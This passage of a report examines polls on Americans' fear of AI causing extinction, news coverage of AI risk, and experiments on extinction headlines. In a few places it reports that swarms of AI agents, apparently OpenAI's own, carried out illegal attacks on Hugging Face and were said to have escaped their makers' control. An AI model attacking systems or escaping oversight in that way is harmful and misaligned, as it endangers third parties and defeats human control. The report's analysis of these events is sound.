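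YouGov labels its question on the causes of extinction a tracking question, meaning one it asks repeatedly. In August 2025, it let 1,128 adults choose up to three causes (YouGov, 2025). Sixteen percent chose "Robots / artificial intelligence", behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). This result isn't directly comparable with Rethink's earlier 4%, because Rethink let people choose only one cause.

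### How much thought is behind the answers

People often give opinions on things they have never thought about. In the late 1970s, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked people about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third took a position. Rethink worried about such pseudo-opinions in its own poll, since AI risk was probably new to most respondents.

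The public has heard far more about AI since then, but in Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll, 53% said they knew just some or hardly anything about it. Half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything, so ignorance doesn't seem to be what makes people worry.

People also seem to spend little of their day worrying about AI. Rethink found in 2023 that 72% of adults worried only a little or not at all in their daily lives about AI's effects. Expecting AI to do more harm than good predicted worry better than expecting extinction did. None of these pollsters has repeated the question about daily worry since, but more recent answers show that people see the danger as somewhat removed from their own lives. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of employed people were concerned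 about their own job.

*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults. When asked to consider five categories of risk, 48.6% put AI in the top two for society, but only 24.1% put it in the top two for themselves. The gap makes sense for harms like job loss or fraud, which affect only some people. But a person who expected everyone to die would rate the risk to society and the risk to themselves equally high, so most of these respondents were probably thinking of other harms.

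When Quinnipiac asked people to choose in September, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll from the same month in which most people worried that AI would harm people on its own, and even more worried about misuse. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that most voters who call extinction likely don't rank AI among their top two issues.

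In the Politico poll, about half of Americans thought that AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity believe what they say, while 26% thought they say it to make their products look powerful. Trust in the industry doesn't explain this, since 74% of respondents in the September Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

### Slow down, pause or ban

The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules for AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. The institute also asked the same voters about a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66%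 to 21%.

A campaigner for a ban could thus quote 82%, 63% or 21% from one survey. The policies differ slightly, because "more powerful than today's" covers a lot of AI that is not smarter than humans. But the alternative offered clearly matters a lot, since the same ban got 63% against one alternative and 21% against another. The 82% came from a statement that respondents could only agree or disagree with, and people tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement that mentions no drawbacks.

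News organisations and universities have polled people about the pace of AI development. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one such poll, run by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

| Choice offered | Poll, all September 2026 | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast, at about the right pace or too slowly | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
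| Slowing AI development would be good or bad | Reuters/Ipsos, in The Straits Times | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AI is "good enough", so pause it to reduce risks, or continue because of its benefits | Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| Stop until people can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, slow down, or one of two other options | Quinnipiac University Poll | 30% stop, 47% slow down |

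Support for a pause was 48% when the only alternative was to continue. When Quinnipiac also offered a slowdown, only 30% chose to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS found that very few people wanted to stop AI development altogether. So a clear majority wants to go slower, a sizeable minority wants a temporary halt, and there is not much evidence of support for a permanent one.

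Most people also put safety ahead of the race with China. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than the United States staying ahead, and 23% said the opposite. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But respondents could call something important without giving anything up, and they answered without being told how far ahead China might get.

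Americans already preferred caution on AI before the incidents of 2026. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reported in August 2023 that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up, in a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) covers a May 2025 poll by Axios and Harris that offered only two options. In that poll, 77% chose getting AI right even if that takes longer, and 23% chose moving fast and making mistakes.

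The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 adults in autumn 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. Respondents first read short descriptions of terms such as "superhuman AI". This was sensible, since many people wouldn't know the terms, but it also means that respondents were judging AI as the sponsor had described it.

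Polls from such groups warrant more caution, mainly because a sponsor chooses the questions and which results to put in the title. But their findings on regulation are similar to those of independent polls. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 78% preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and in the September Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slow development. The institute also published the 21% support for the ban, which is awkward for other campaigners who worry about extinction.

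Small changes in a question can also shift support for a pause. In April 2023, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for the proposed pause, depending on the wording. In one version, it told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter asking for the pause. Rethink told respondents only that "some" had signed and that other technology leaders disagreed, and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. The Politico figures from September 2026 (48% to 31%) are no better for the pause, despite three years of warnings and a summer of incidents in between. The questions differ too much to show that support fell, but a claim that it has surged would need other evidence.

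### Whether the summer of 2026 changed minds

To tell whether the Hugging Face attack and the other incidents moved opinion, we need questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after them. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives:

| Quinnipiac poll | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
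| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

Americans became much more pessimistic in the year before the incidents, and then their answers barely changed. Sampling error could easily explain the two-point fall that followed, but not the earlier 11-point rise. In the year of that rise, the share who thought AI would reduce job opportunities also grew, from 56% to 70%.

The Straits Times reports that 39% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September said AI is having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the series began in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of three points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin of error for the difference between them is √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2 points, so the three-point rise is compatible with no change.

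The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania interviewed largely the same people twice, from 17 February to 20 March and from 16 June to 19 July. The second round ended a day before OpenAI found out that its own agents were probably behind the attack, so these interviews show opinion before most of the news. In the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the share who expected AI's effect on the country over ten years to be negative went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% to 68%. Both changes are within the margin of error.

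But opposition to new data centres in respondents' own areas rose from 49% to 61% in those four months, so American opinion on AI can move quickly. Trippenbach and colleagues would expect this shift, because people can see and hear data centres and blame them for their electricity bills.

None of these repeated questions is about extinction. An attack on a software company could make people more afraid of losing control of AI without changing their view of AI in daily life. Quinnipiac's March release has no figure on human survival to compare with September's 73%. The nearest earlier figures come from YouGov, which asked Americans how concerned they were that AI could end the human race. In spring 2023, 18% were very concerned and 28% somewhat concerned (46% together), according to Rethink Priorities. In March 2025, 37% were concerned, according to the Future of Life Institute. The difference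 between that 37% and Quinnipiac's 73% doesn't show that fear doubled, because the polls differ in method and it is much easier to agree that AI "could potentially threaten" humanity than that it could "end" it. Fear may have grown over the summer, but these polls aren't comparable enough to establish that.

### Other countries and the experts

In spring 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about the growing use of AI. The United States and Italy had the highest share of people who were more concerned than excited, at 50%, compared with 16% in South Korea. The median across all 25 countries was 34%, and the largest group was people who felt equally concerned and excited.

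Ipsos found an even larger gap in 2024, when it asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. In China 83% agreed, compared with 39% in the United States. Online samples in China overrepresent educated people in cities, which probably exaggerates the difference. Both surveys are also about AI in general, and respondents who are enthusiastic about useful software may not have considered superintelligence at all.

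In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 60% of British adults supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans. ControlAI, which was already campaigning for such limits, commissioned the poll. The result is close to the 64% of Americans who answered either "not yet" or "never" in a Future of Life Institute survey.

Experts are far more optimistic than the public about ordinary uses of AI. In 2024 Pew surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts and more than 5,000 other adults. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The public was also more likely to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs (64%, compared with 39% of the experts).

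Views on extinction are harder to compare, because the researchers gave probabilities and the public rated the risk in words. The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power at 5%. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the question, put it at 10% or more. In 2026, a third of Americans saw a "high risk", which could reasonably describe even a 5% chance of killing everyone. If "high risk" means 10% or more, researchers were at least as alarmed in 2023 as the public was in 2026.

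Wording affects experts' answers too. In the AI Impacts survey, some researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment for any reason, while others estimated the chance that this would happen because humans couldn't control AI. The median answer was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second, even though the second event is part of the first and so can't be more likely.

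Polls that ask the public for a number can be even less reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median answer was about 5%. When it asked a different group to answer in odds, and gave them examples of unlikely events for comparison, the median was about one in 15 million. The answers depended so much on how the question was asked that respondents probably had no particular probability in mind.

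### Age and party

Younger Americans are more pessimistic about AI in most of these polls. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that 70% of people under 30 in the AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 60% of those aged 60 and over. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. YouGov found that 21% of people under 30 put AI among the most likely causes of extinction, compared with 11% of those aged 65 and over.

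The AI Policy Institute got the opposite result. In its survey, 41% of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and over. It used opt-in panels, which Pew warned in 2024 can be especially unreliable for young adults, some of whom click through without reading. This can't be the whole explanation, because YouGov's panel is also opt-in. The wording of the question probably matters more, because respondents had to weigh excitement against concern, and young people are more excited about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 35% of Generation Z were at least somewhat excited about AI, compared with 20% of the oldest generation, but 81% of Generation Z expected fewer jobs.

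In Annenberg's summer interviews, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users. But young adults were more pessimistic than retired people, even though they used AI more.

Party differences vary with the question. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll (40% to 24%) and to say in the AP-NORC poll that AI was developing too fast (76% to 54%). In the Politico poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, as did 60% of Trump voters. In The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), which breaks these answers down further, 17% of each group thought that destruction was almost certain. Most of the gap came from people who called the risk "significant", who made up 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters.

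Trump's "hoax" posts may have widened the gap between Democrats and Republicans in concern about AI, but they didn't create it. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties in how risky people thought AI was for society (48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans). But in March 2026, six months before the posts, Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI.

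In older polls, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name AI as a cause of extinction, by 6% to 3% in Rethink's 2023 poll and by 18% to 12% in YouGov's 2025 poll. This gap probably reflects views on climate change more than views on AI. In the YouGov poll, 56% of Democrats but only 12% of Republicans used one of their three choices on climate change, which left Republicans with more choices for other causes. The ABC poll is the better guide to how the parties differ because people could rate extinction by AI without having to choose it over other causes.

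### A question that would show firm belief

YouGov's tracking question is useful because it has been asked repeatedly and allows AI to be compared with other dangers. Its weakness is that respondents choose the most likely causes of extinction without saying whether they think extinction is likely, so someone who is sure it won't happen for a million years can still select three causes.

Rethink's question is the better one to repeat. It asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction within the next 50 years, so it specifies an outcome and a time limit, and it measures belief rather than feeling. In April 2023, before most of the warnings, 22% answered "moderately likely" or more, which gives later polls a baseline. Pollsters should ask it before any other question about AI, so that a list of alarming topics doesn't influence the answer, and they should let people say they have never thought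 about it.

Pollsters should also put the question to the same people twice, as Annenberg did with its questions. Among the people Annenberg interviewed in both rounds, answers about AI's effect on the country had a correlation of 0.64, where 0 means the first answer doesn't help predict the second and 1 means it predicts it perfectly. This suggests that people had real opinions about AI in general, but only moderately stable ones. Their views on extinction may be less stable, since most of them have thought about it less.

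Suppose pollsters interview the same 1,000 people in January and June, and 220 answer "moderately likely" or more each time. If these are firm beliefs, nearly all of the 220 will be the same people. If everyone is answering at random, only about 48 people will give that answer twice (0.22 × 0.22 × 1,000). The headline figure would be 22% in both cases. The number who give the same answer twice is the one to track over the years, because it could change a lot before the headline figure moved.

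## What news media report about AI risk

Weiss-Blatt thinks journalists have spread panic about extinction, while Bender thinks they repeat what companies want people to believe about their products. ControlAI kept meeting lawmakers who knew little about AI, which would be odd if the news were full of warnings about extinction. In tens of thousands of articles up to late 2024, researchers mostly found neither panic nor hype. AI news was largely about products, business, jobs and privacy, and a small share of it mentioned the end of humanity.

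### How a content analysis works

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, analysed the same coverage twice, once by hand and once by computer. They chose one quality paper and one tabloid in each of four countries (*The Guardian* and *The Sun* in Britain, for example) and searched a database for articles from November 2020 to November 2022 that contained "artificial intelligence" or its German equivalents. They left out the abbreviation "AI" because it also matched things like authors' initials. The search found 2,594 articles, and 1,588 remained after they dropped those that mentioned AI without making any point about it.

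They then defined six frames for coders to look for. The one that matters most here, "boon and bane", covers sweeping claims that AI will solve the world's problems or bring about humanity's downfall. Eleven coders marked every frame they found and noted who was speaking. Coders can disagree about such things, so the researchers had them practise and then tested their agreement on 110 articles. Two people who merely guess will sometimes give the same answer, and the test corrects for that:

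*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

Kappa, which measures how much coders agree beyond chance, was 0.70 for frames and 0.72 for speakers. If coders choose among seven labels, random guesses match one time in seven, so a kappa of 0.70 means they agreed about 74% of the time. That is good enough for broad comparisons, but a difference of a point or two is too small to mean much.

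For the computer version, one program picked out names that were the subject of a sentence, and another sorted the articles' words into topics with a positive or negative tone. The two methods gave very different answers about who does the talking:

| Who speaks | Coded by hand | Coded by computer |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% |
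| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% |

The program missed journalists, who do much of the explaining in their own articles but hardly ever name themselves there. It also counted politicians whom an article only mentioned. The human coders found mostly favourable claims, while the program found more unfavourable ones because it scored words without understanding their context. For example, an article about software that detects deadly tumours early reports good news but contains many frightening words. Readers who see a claim that most AI coverage is negative therefore have reason to check whether people or a program classified the coverage.

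The hand-coded results give a rough measure of how common apocalyptic coverage of AI was before ChatGPT. Of the 6,841 frames, 277 (4%) presented AI as a force that might overpower or destroy humanity. Almost three times as many, 802, presented it as a wonder. When business people made either kind of sweeping claim, it was euphoric 87% of the time. Campaigners, citizens and non-scientific experts were much more pessimistic, with 44% of their sweeping claims being apocalyptic.

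### American newspapers before ChatGPT

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, coded 208 articles published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* from July 2021 to June 2022. The sample ends five months before ChatGPT appeared, so it doesn't describe the press today.

Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and costs in 37%. This gap comes mostly from *The Wall Street Journal*, which writes for business readers and supplied 100 of the 208 articles. Of its articles, 58% were mainly about benefits, compared with 38% in the *Times* and 29% in the *Post*. If each paper counted equally, the gap would narrow to 42% versus 40%.

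Grand promises were rare, and articles more often said that AI had not met earlier ones. Over half mentioned its technical limitations. Only five of the 208 raised the fear of mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and then usually in complaints about hype. *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) describes a study of even older coverage, British and American news from 1977 to 2019, in which "superintelligence" was one of four frames, all of them focused on positive aspects of AI.

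### The surge of spring 2023

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compares news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 with coverage in the six months after. It uses 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*, whereas most earlier studies relied on paywalled papers such as *The New York Times*.

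Their searches returned 15,539 pages. Nearly a third were copies or near-copies of other articles, and many others didn't mention AI in the text. The final set had 5,846 articles about AI, with about 49,000 sentences that named it. A program labelled the situation in each sentence. For example, in a sentence about artists warning against AI-generated images, it would identify a warning, the artists as the people giving it, and the images as its subject. The researchers counted these labels to tell whether AI appeared more often as something people feared, which a count of gloomy words can't show.

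Attention to AI rose tenfold in the six months after the launch. AI also became more closely associated with danger, and experts and political leaders became more prominent in the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages, so the true rise could be somewhat smaller, but there was certainly a surge. Vicsek and colleagues used a separate database to count articles in the three newspapers they studied, and found a peak in 2019, a decline, and then a steep rise in 2023. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) shows that the share of news mentioning AI grew in both the United States and Brazil from 2022 onwards.

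Ryazanov and colleagues' sample ends on 31 May 2023. It includes coverage of the March letter asking for a pause and of Hinton's departure from Google, but only the first day or so of coverage of the one-sentence statement on extinction, which appeared on 30 May.

A surge like this can expose readers to many more mentions of extinction even if the share of AI articles that mention it stays the same. Suppose a site publishes 100 articles on AI a month and 3% of them mention extinction. A regular reader sees the subject about once every ten days. If the site starts publishing 1,000 a month and the share stays at 3%, the reader sees it about once a day and may reasonably feel surrounded by doom, while a researcher who measures only the share would find no change.

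### Extinction among the other risks

For what happened next, the largest study is by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They collected news in English from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024, and had the AI model GPT-4o read it. It found at least one harm or risk in 16,312 of 42,853 articles. Those articles covered the following risks (one article can count more than once):

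| Type of risk | Share of articles that report harms |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and deception in politics | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and bias | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six risk types, appearing in about 1,180 articles, or just under 3% of those analysed. The researchers started with twelve types and kept the six that GPT-4o could recognise well enough, so the ranking does not cover every risk in the news.

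Even for these six, the numbers are approximate. When the researchers compared GPT-4o's labels with their own on 1,060 examples, its average score was 0.60 out of 1. If GPT-4o found 75% of the articles about existential risk, and 65% of the articles it labeled that way really were about it, the true share would be 7.2% × 0.65 ÷ 0.75, or about 6%. An error of that size would still leave existential risk a minor subject. A bigger worry is that the researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they had selected. Paywalls were one of the main reasons, so papers that charge readers are probably underrepresented.

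Counting "existential" and related words may also miss articles that only imply the danger. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used computer analysis of millions of newspaper articles and social media posts from 2018 to 2024, along with 57 interviews with people who work in AI, to identify three main debates. One includes the question of whether to slow AI down or speed it up, which a reporter can cover at length without mentioning extinction.

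### Left and right

Right-leaning outlets in the 27-country sample covered existential risk slightly more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined this divide more closely, using news from six countries over the same period. GPT-4o matched the researchers' own labels much better in this study, with an average score of 0.90. The comparison between left and right used 7,893 articles from American outlets.

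This study includes extinction in a wider category, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which appeared in about 20% of the American articles. Within that category, outlets on the left wrote mainly about unreliable products, such as a chatbot whose safeguards people could easily get around, while outlets on the right wrote more about AI wiping out humankind or people losing control of civilisation. The researchers illustrate this difference with quotations but don't count it, and only about 460 of the articles came from outlets they class as right-biased, so it needs further research before it can be treated as a finding.

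The same thing happened with other labels, such as discrimination. Both sides wrote a lot about it, but right-leaning outlets often complained about bias against conservatives, while left-leaning ones reported on mortgage software that turned down people of colour. A table of topics would make their coverage look alike. Graves-Sandriman makes a related complaint that some scholars claim to have found frames when they have only listed topics.

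The ABC poll of October 2026 found that Democrats were more afraid of extinction than Republicans. The reverse would be true if people simply absorbed the emphasis of the outlets on their own side, though the coverage may well have changed in the two years after this sample ended.

### Who gets quoted

Nielsen argues in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* that companies shape how the news media cover AI. In 2018, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute, which he directed, found that nearly 60% of British articles on AI were tied to an industry product, initiative or announcement. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nielsen acknowledges that some articles are about killer robots, but a review of 30 studies found that most of the studies described coverage as largely positive and economic in focus.

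Vicsek and colleagues show how much the choice of source matters. Three quarters of the articles they studied cited someone from a company. When everyone in an article had a stake in the product under discussion, 71% of articles were mainly about benefits, compared with 12% when no one did. University researchers were also enthusiastic about their own inventions, so quoting a professor isn't enough to ensure a disinterested view.

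This doesn't prove that the sources caused the tone, because a story's topic can affect both. Reporters naturally call the makers of a new product when they write about it, but not when they investigate a wrongful arrest. Reporters can also disagree with the people they quote. At *The New York Times*, 38% of the articles that cited only people with a stake still stressed the downsides, compared with 7% at *The Wall Street Journal*.

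Vicsek and colleagues found that 63% of articles featuring a politician or official mainly stressed costs. Zai and colleagues, however, found that most claims politicians made about progress, the economy or AI's grand future were favourable. These findings can both be true because Vicsek and colleagues judged whole articles, while Zai and colleagues judged what each speaker said, and a critical article can quote a minister praising AI.

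A few people also dominate the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study of 30 years of American and British news in which the ten most-cited AI scholars took up 70% of the space given to such experts, and women made up only 6% of the sample. In another study, one reporter, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles. When so few people shape the coverage, one person's change of mind can look like a shift in expert opinion. Before ChatGPT, activists appeared in only eight of the 208 American articles.

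### Drama and its comparisons

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch paper *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian paper *Folha de S.Paulo* from June 2020 to September 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of the study, they think "hype" is the wrong word for such coverage. They describe it as a "mediated technological drama" in which governments, companies, experts and citizens struggle over AI, and journalists take part. All three papers treated AI's arrival as unavoidable but its outcome as undecided.

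Magalhães thinks this serves the big technology companies, because readers who believe AI is inevitable have less reason to listen to anyone who wants to stop it. Yudkowsky and Soares could make the same complaint, because a newspaper can report their fear of extinction in full and still weaken their case for a halt if it treats further development as inevitable.

Comparisons with nuclear weapons and climate change were common in all three papers, and they suggest different responses. The nuclear comparison brings to mind treaties and inspectors, but also an arms race. The climate comparison suggests a slow, shared problem that governments can reduce gradually, which doesn't fit a sudden takeover well. Older images such as Pandora's box and Frankenstein's monster, which Zai and colleagues trace through earlier research on technology news, suggest no policy.

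### The surge of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, until then little known, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Hubinger's estimate, Amodei's essay and Trump's "hoax" posts followed within a week. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, most Americans said they had followed the calls for a slowdown. Nobody seems to have published a count of that month's articles comparable to the counts for 2023, so the size of the surge in coverage is still unknown.

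The commentary suggests that the summer's incidents made the warnings harder to dismiss. Kommersant's *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»* (2026), a Russian review of the world's press, found that commentators accepted there was a problem, although some suspected business leaders of selfish motives. A writer in *Der Spiegel* admitted that six months earlier he would probably have taken the warnings for publicity. He changed his mind after swarms of agents carried out illegal attacks and independent experts described them. *The Times* of London invoked H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*.

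Others doubted the people giving the warnings. Charter97's *WSJ* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* column by Gabriele Mazzini, who advised scepticism when executives about to sell shares announce that their own systems have escaped their control. According to Kommersant, the *Journal* had treated the dispute as a monumental crisis for the industry. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) objects that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption leaves out data centres and AI weapons.

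Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Эксперты оценили способность ИИ действительно уничтожить человечество* (2026) reports that *The Guardian* asked specialists about six statements on AI. Amodei had said that a swarm of bots might take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Gary Marcus called that absurd because much of the internet runs on well-defended systems at Google, Amazon and Cloudflare. Alan Woodward, a security professor at the University of Surrey, added that the internet is too varied for one piece of software to survive in every part of it. Even an engineer at Hugging Face, which the agents had attacked, thought the claim was nonsense. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, saying that nobody can prove or refute such a number.

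This is more useful to readers than uniform alarm or blanket dismissal because it separates a claim about the internet that engineers can assess now from a forecast about extinction that they can't. It may not have been typical, though. Linehan (2026) complained in the *Irish Times* article *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that coverage of the debate leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers".

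Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, a Romanian account of a *New York Times* essay, groups Coxon's warning with alarms about climate change and Covid-19. The essay argues that such warnings extrapolate a rising trend to a possible fate for humanity and ignore how people respond along the way. That is a reasonable criticism of the style, but Covid-19 is an awkward example because the people who extrapolated the rising trend in February 2020 were right to worry.

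### Who pays for AI journalism

Donors who worry about AI also help pay for reporting on it. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has received money from Open Philanthropy, pays for early-career reporters to work in established newsrooms. Tarbell tells critics that its donors have no say over stories and that the newsrooms choose and edit what its fellows write. This is a good answer to the suspicion that donors dictate articles, but a weaker one to the concern that their money determines how many reporters cover AI risk. The same concern applies to donors with other priorities, such as those who fund the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network, which supports investigations into present harms.

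AI companies pay publishers far more. In May 2024 News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, the *New York Post* and *The Sun*, agreed to let OpenAI use its journalism in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That is about $50 million a year to one publisher, roughly the yearly average of Weiss-Blatt's total for all spending on existential risk. OpenAI also gave $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. *The New York Times*, however, sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission, so its financial interests conflict with OpenAI's.

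Some outlets have ties to several parties with an interest in AI. Vox's Future Perfect section has disclosed in its articles that Vox Media has a partnership with OpenAI, and that the section receives money from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Vox says its reporting is independent and the foundation has no editorial input. Disclosure helps readers judge the articles for themselves, but they still can't see which stories an editor decided not to run.

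There is little evidence on whether any of this money changes coverage. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, already owned *The Washington Post* when Vicsek and colleagues found it the most critical of their three papers, which counts against a simple theory that owners' interests determine coverage. But that was before Amazon invested billions in Anthropic. Researchers could learn more by comparing how coverage changed at a newspaper after it signed a deal with how it changed over the same months at papers that signed none.

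### The sample that is missing

None of the samples described here runs past 2024, so we can't use them to learn how reporters covered the attack on Hugging Face, whether September's warnings displaced other AI news, or whether the sceptics' views appeared outside a few opinion pages.

A better sample would cover 2022 through 2026 without gaps and include paywalled newspapers and broadcasters as well as free sites. The search terms would need to include "super intelligence", and human coders would need to determine which sense of the term each writer meant. If about 7% of the articles in a given period mention existential risk, researchers need a random sample of about 2,500 articles from that period to measure the share to within one percentage point.

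For each article, coders should record whether the risk appears in the headline or is only mentioned in passing, who raises it, and whether anyone with relevant knowledge responds. If Weiss-Blatt is right, they will find many headlines about extinction in articles that include no such response. If Bender is right, they will find that frightening articles leave companies' claims about the power of their systems unchecked as often as admiring ones do. If coverage nearly disappears a few weeks after each surge, campaigners will have good reason to say that the public still seldom hears about the risk.

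## Whether warnings change minds

Few experiments have tested how warnings about AI affect people, and article counts show only how often people come across such warnings. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI, of which only about 31 (12.4%) used survey experiments. Hardly any of the empirical work was about AGI.

The early experiments were about AI in general. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe's American survey, published in January 2019, included several, and each respondent had an equal chance of seeing each version (*Appendix B*). Communication researchers later gave people texts that presented AI as social progress or as a Pandora's box, sometimes with pictures of frightening film robots. Such texts can influence how much people support AI development. But someone may oppose AI because of their job, so general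 support is a poor measure of fear of extinction.

### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the critics' claim that warnings about existential risk draw attention away from present harms. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people recruited on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. One group read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a catastrophic threat. Another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ only in topic.

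Because chance decided who read what, the groups should have started out with similar worries. If the extinction headlines distract people, those who read them should rate present harms lower than the control group does. The table gives the average differences from the control group:

| What people rated after extinction headlines | February (3,000 people) | May (3,000) | June (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
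| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not comparable | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harm (1–10) | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm if it happens (1–10) | not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made catastrophe seem somewhat more possible, and they did not make present harms seem less likely. The only sign of distraction is the May estimate of −0.42, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. The June experiment, which they ran partly to check such results, found a small change in the other direction that chance could easily explain. The two estimates seem about equally precise and average roughly −0.15 on a ten-point scale, so a slight distraction is still possible but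 a large one is unlikely.

In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the existential statements literally.

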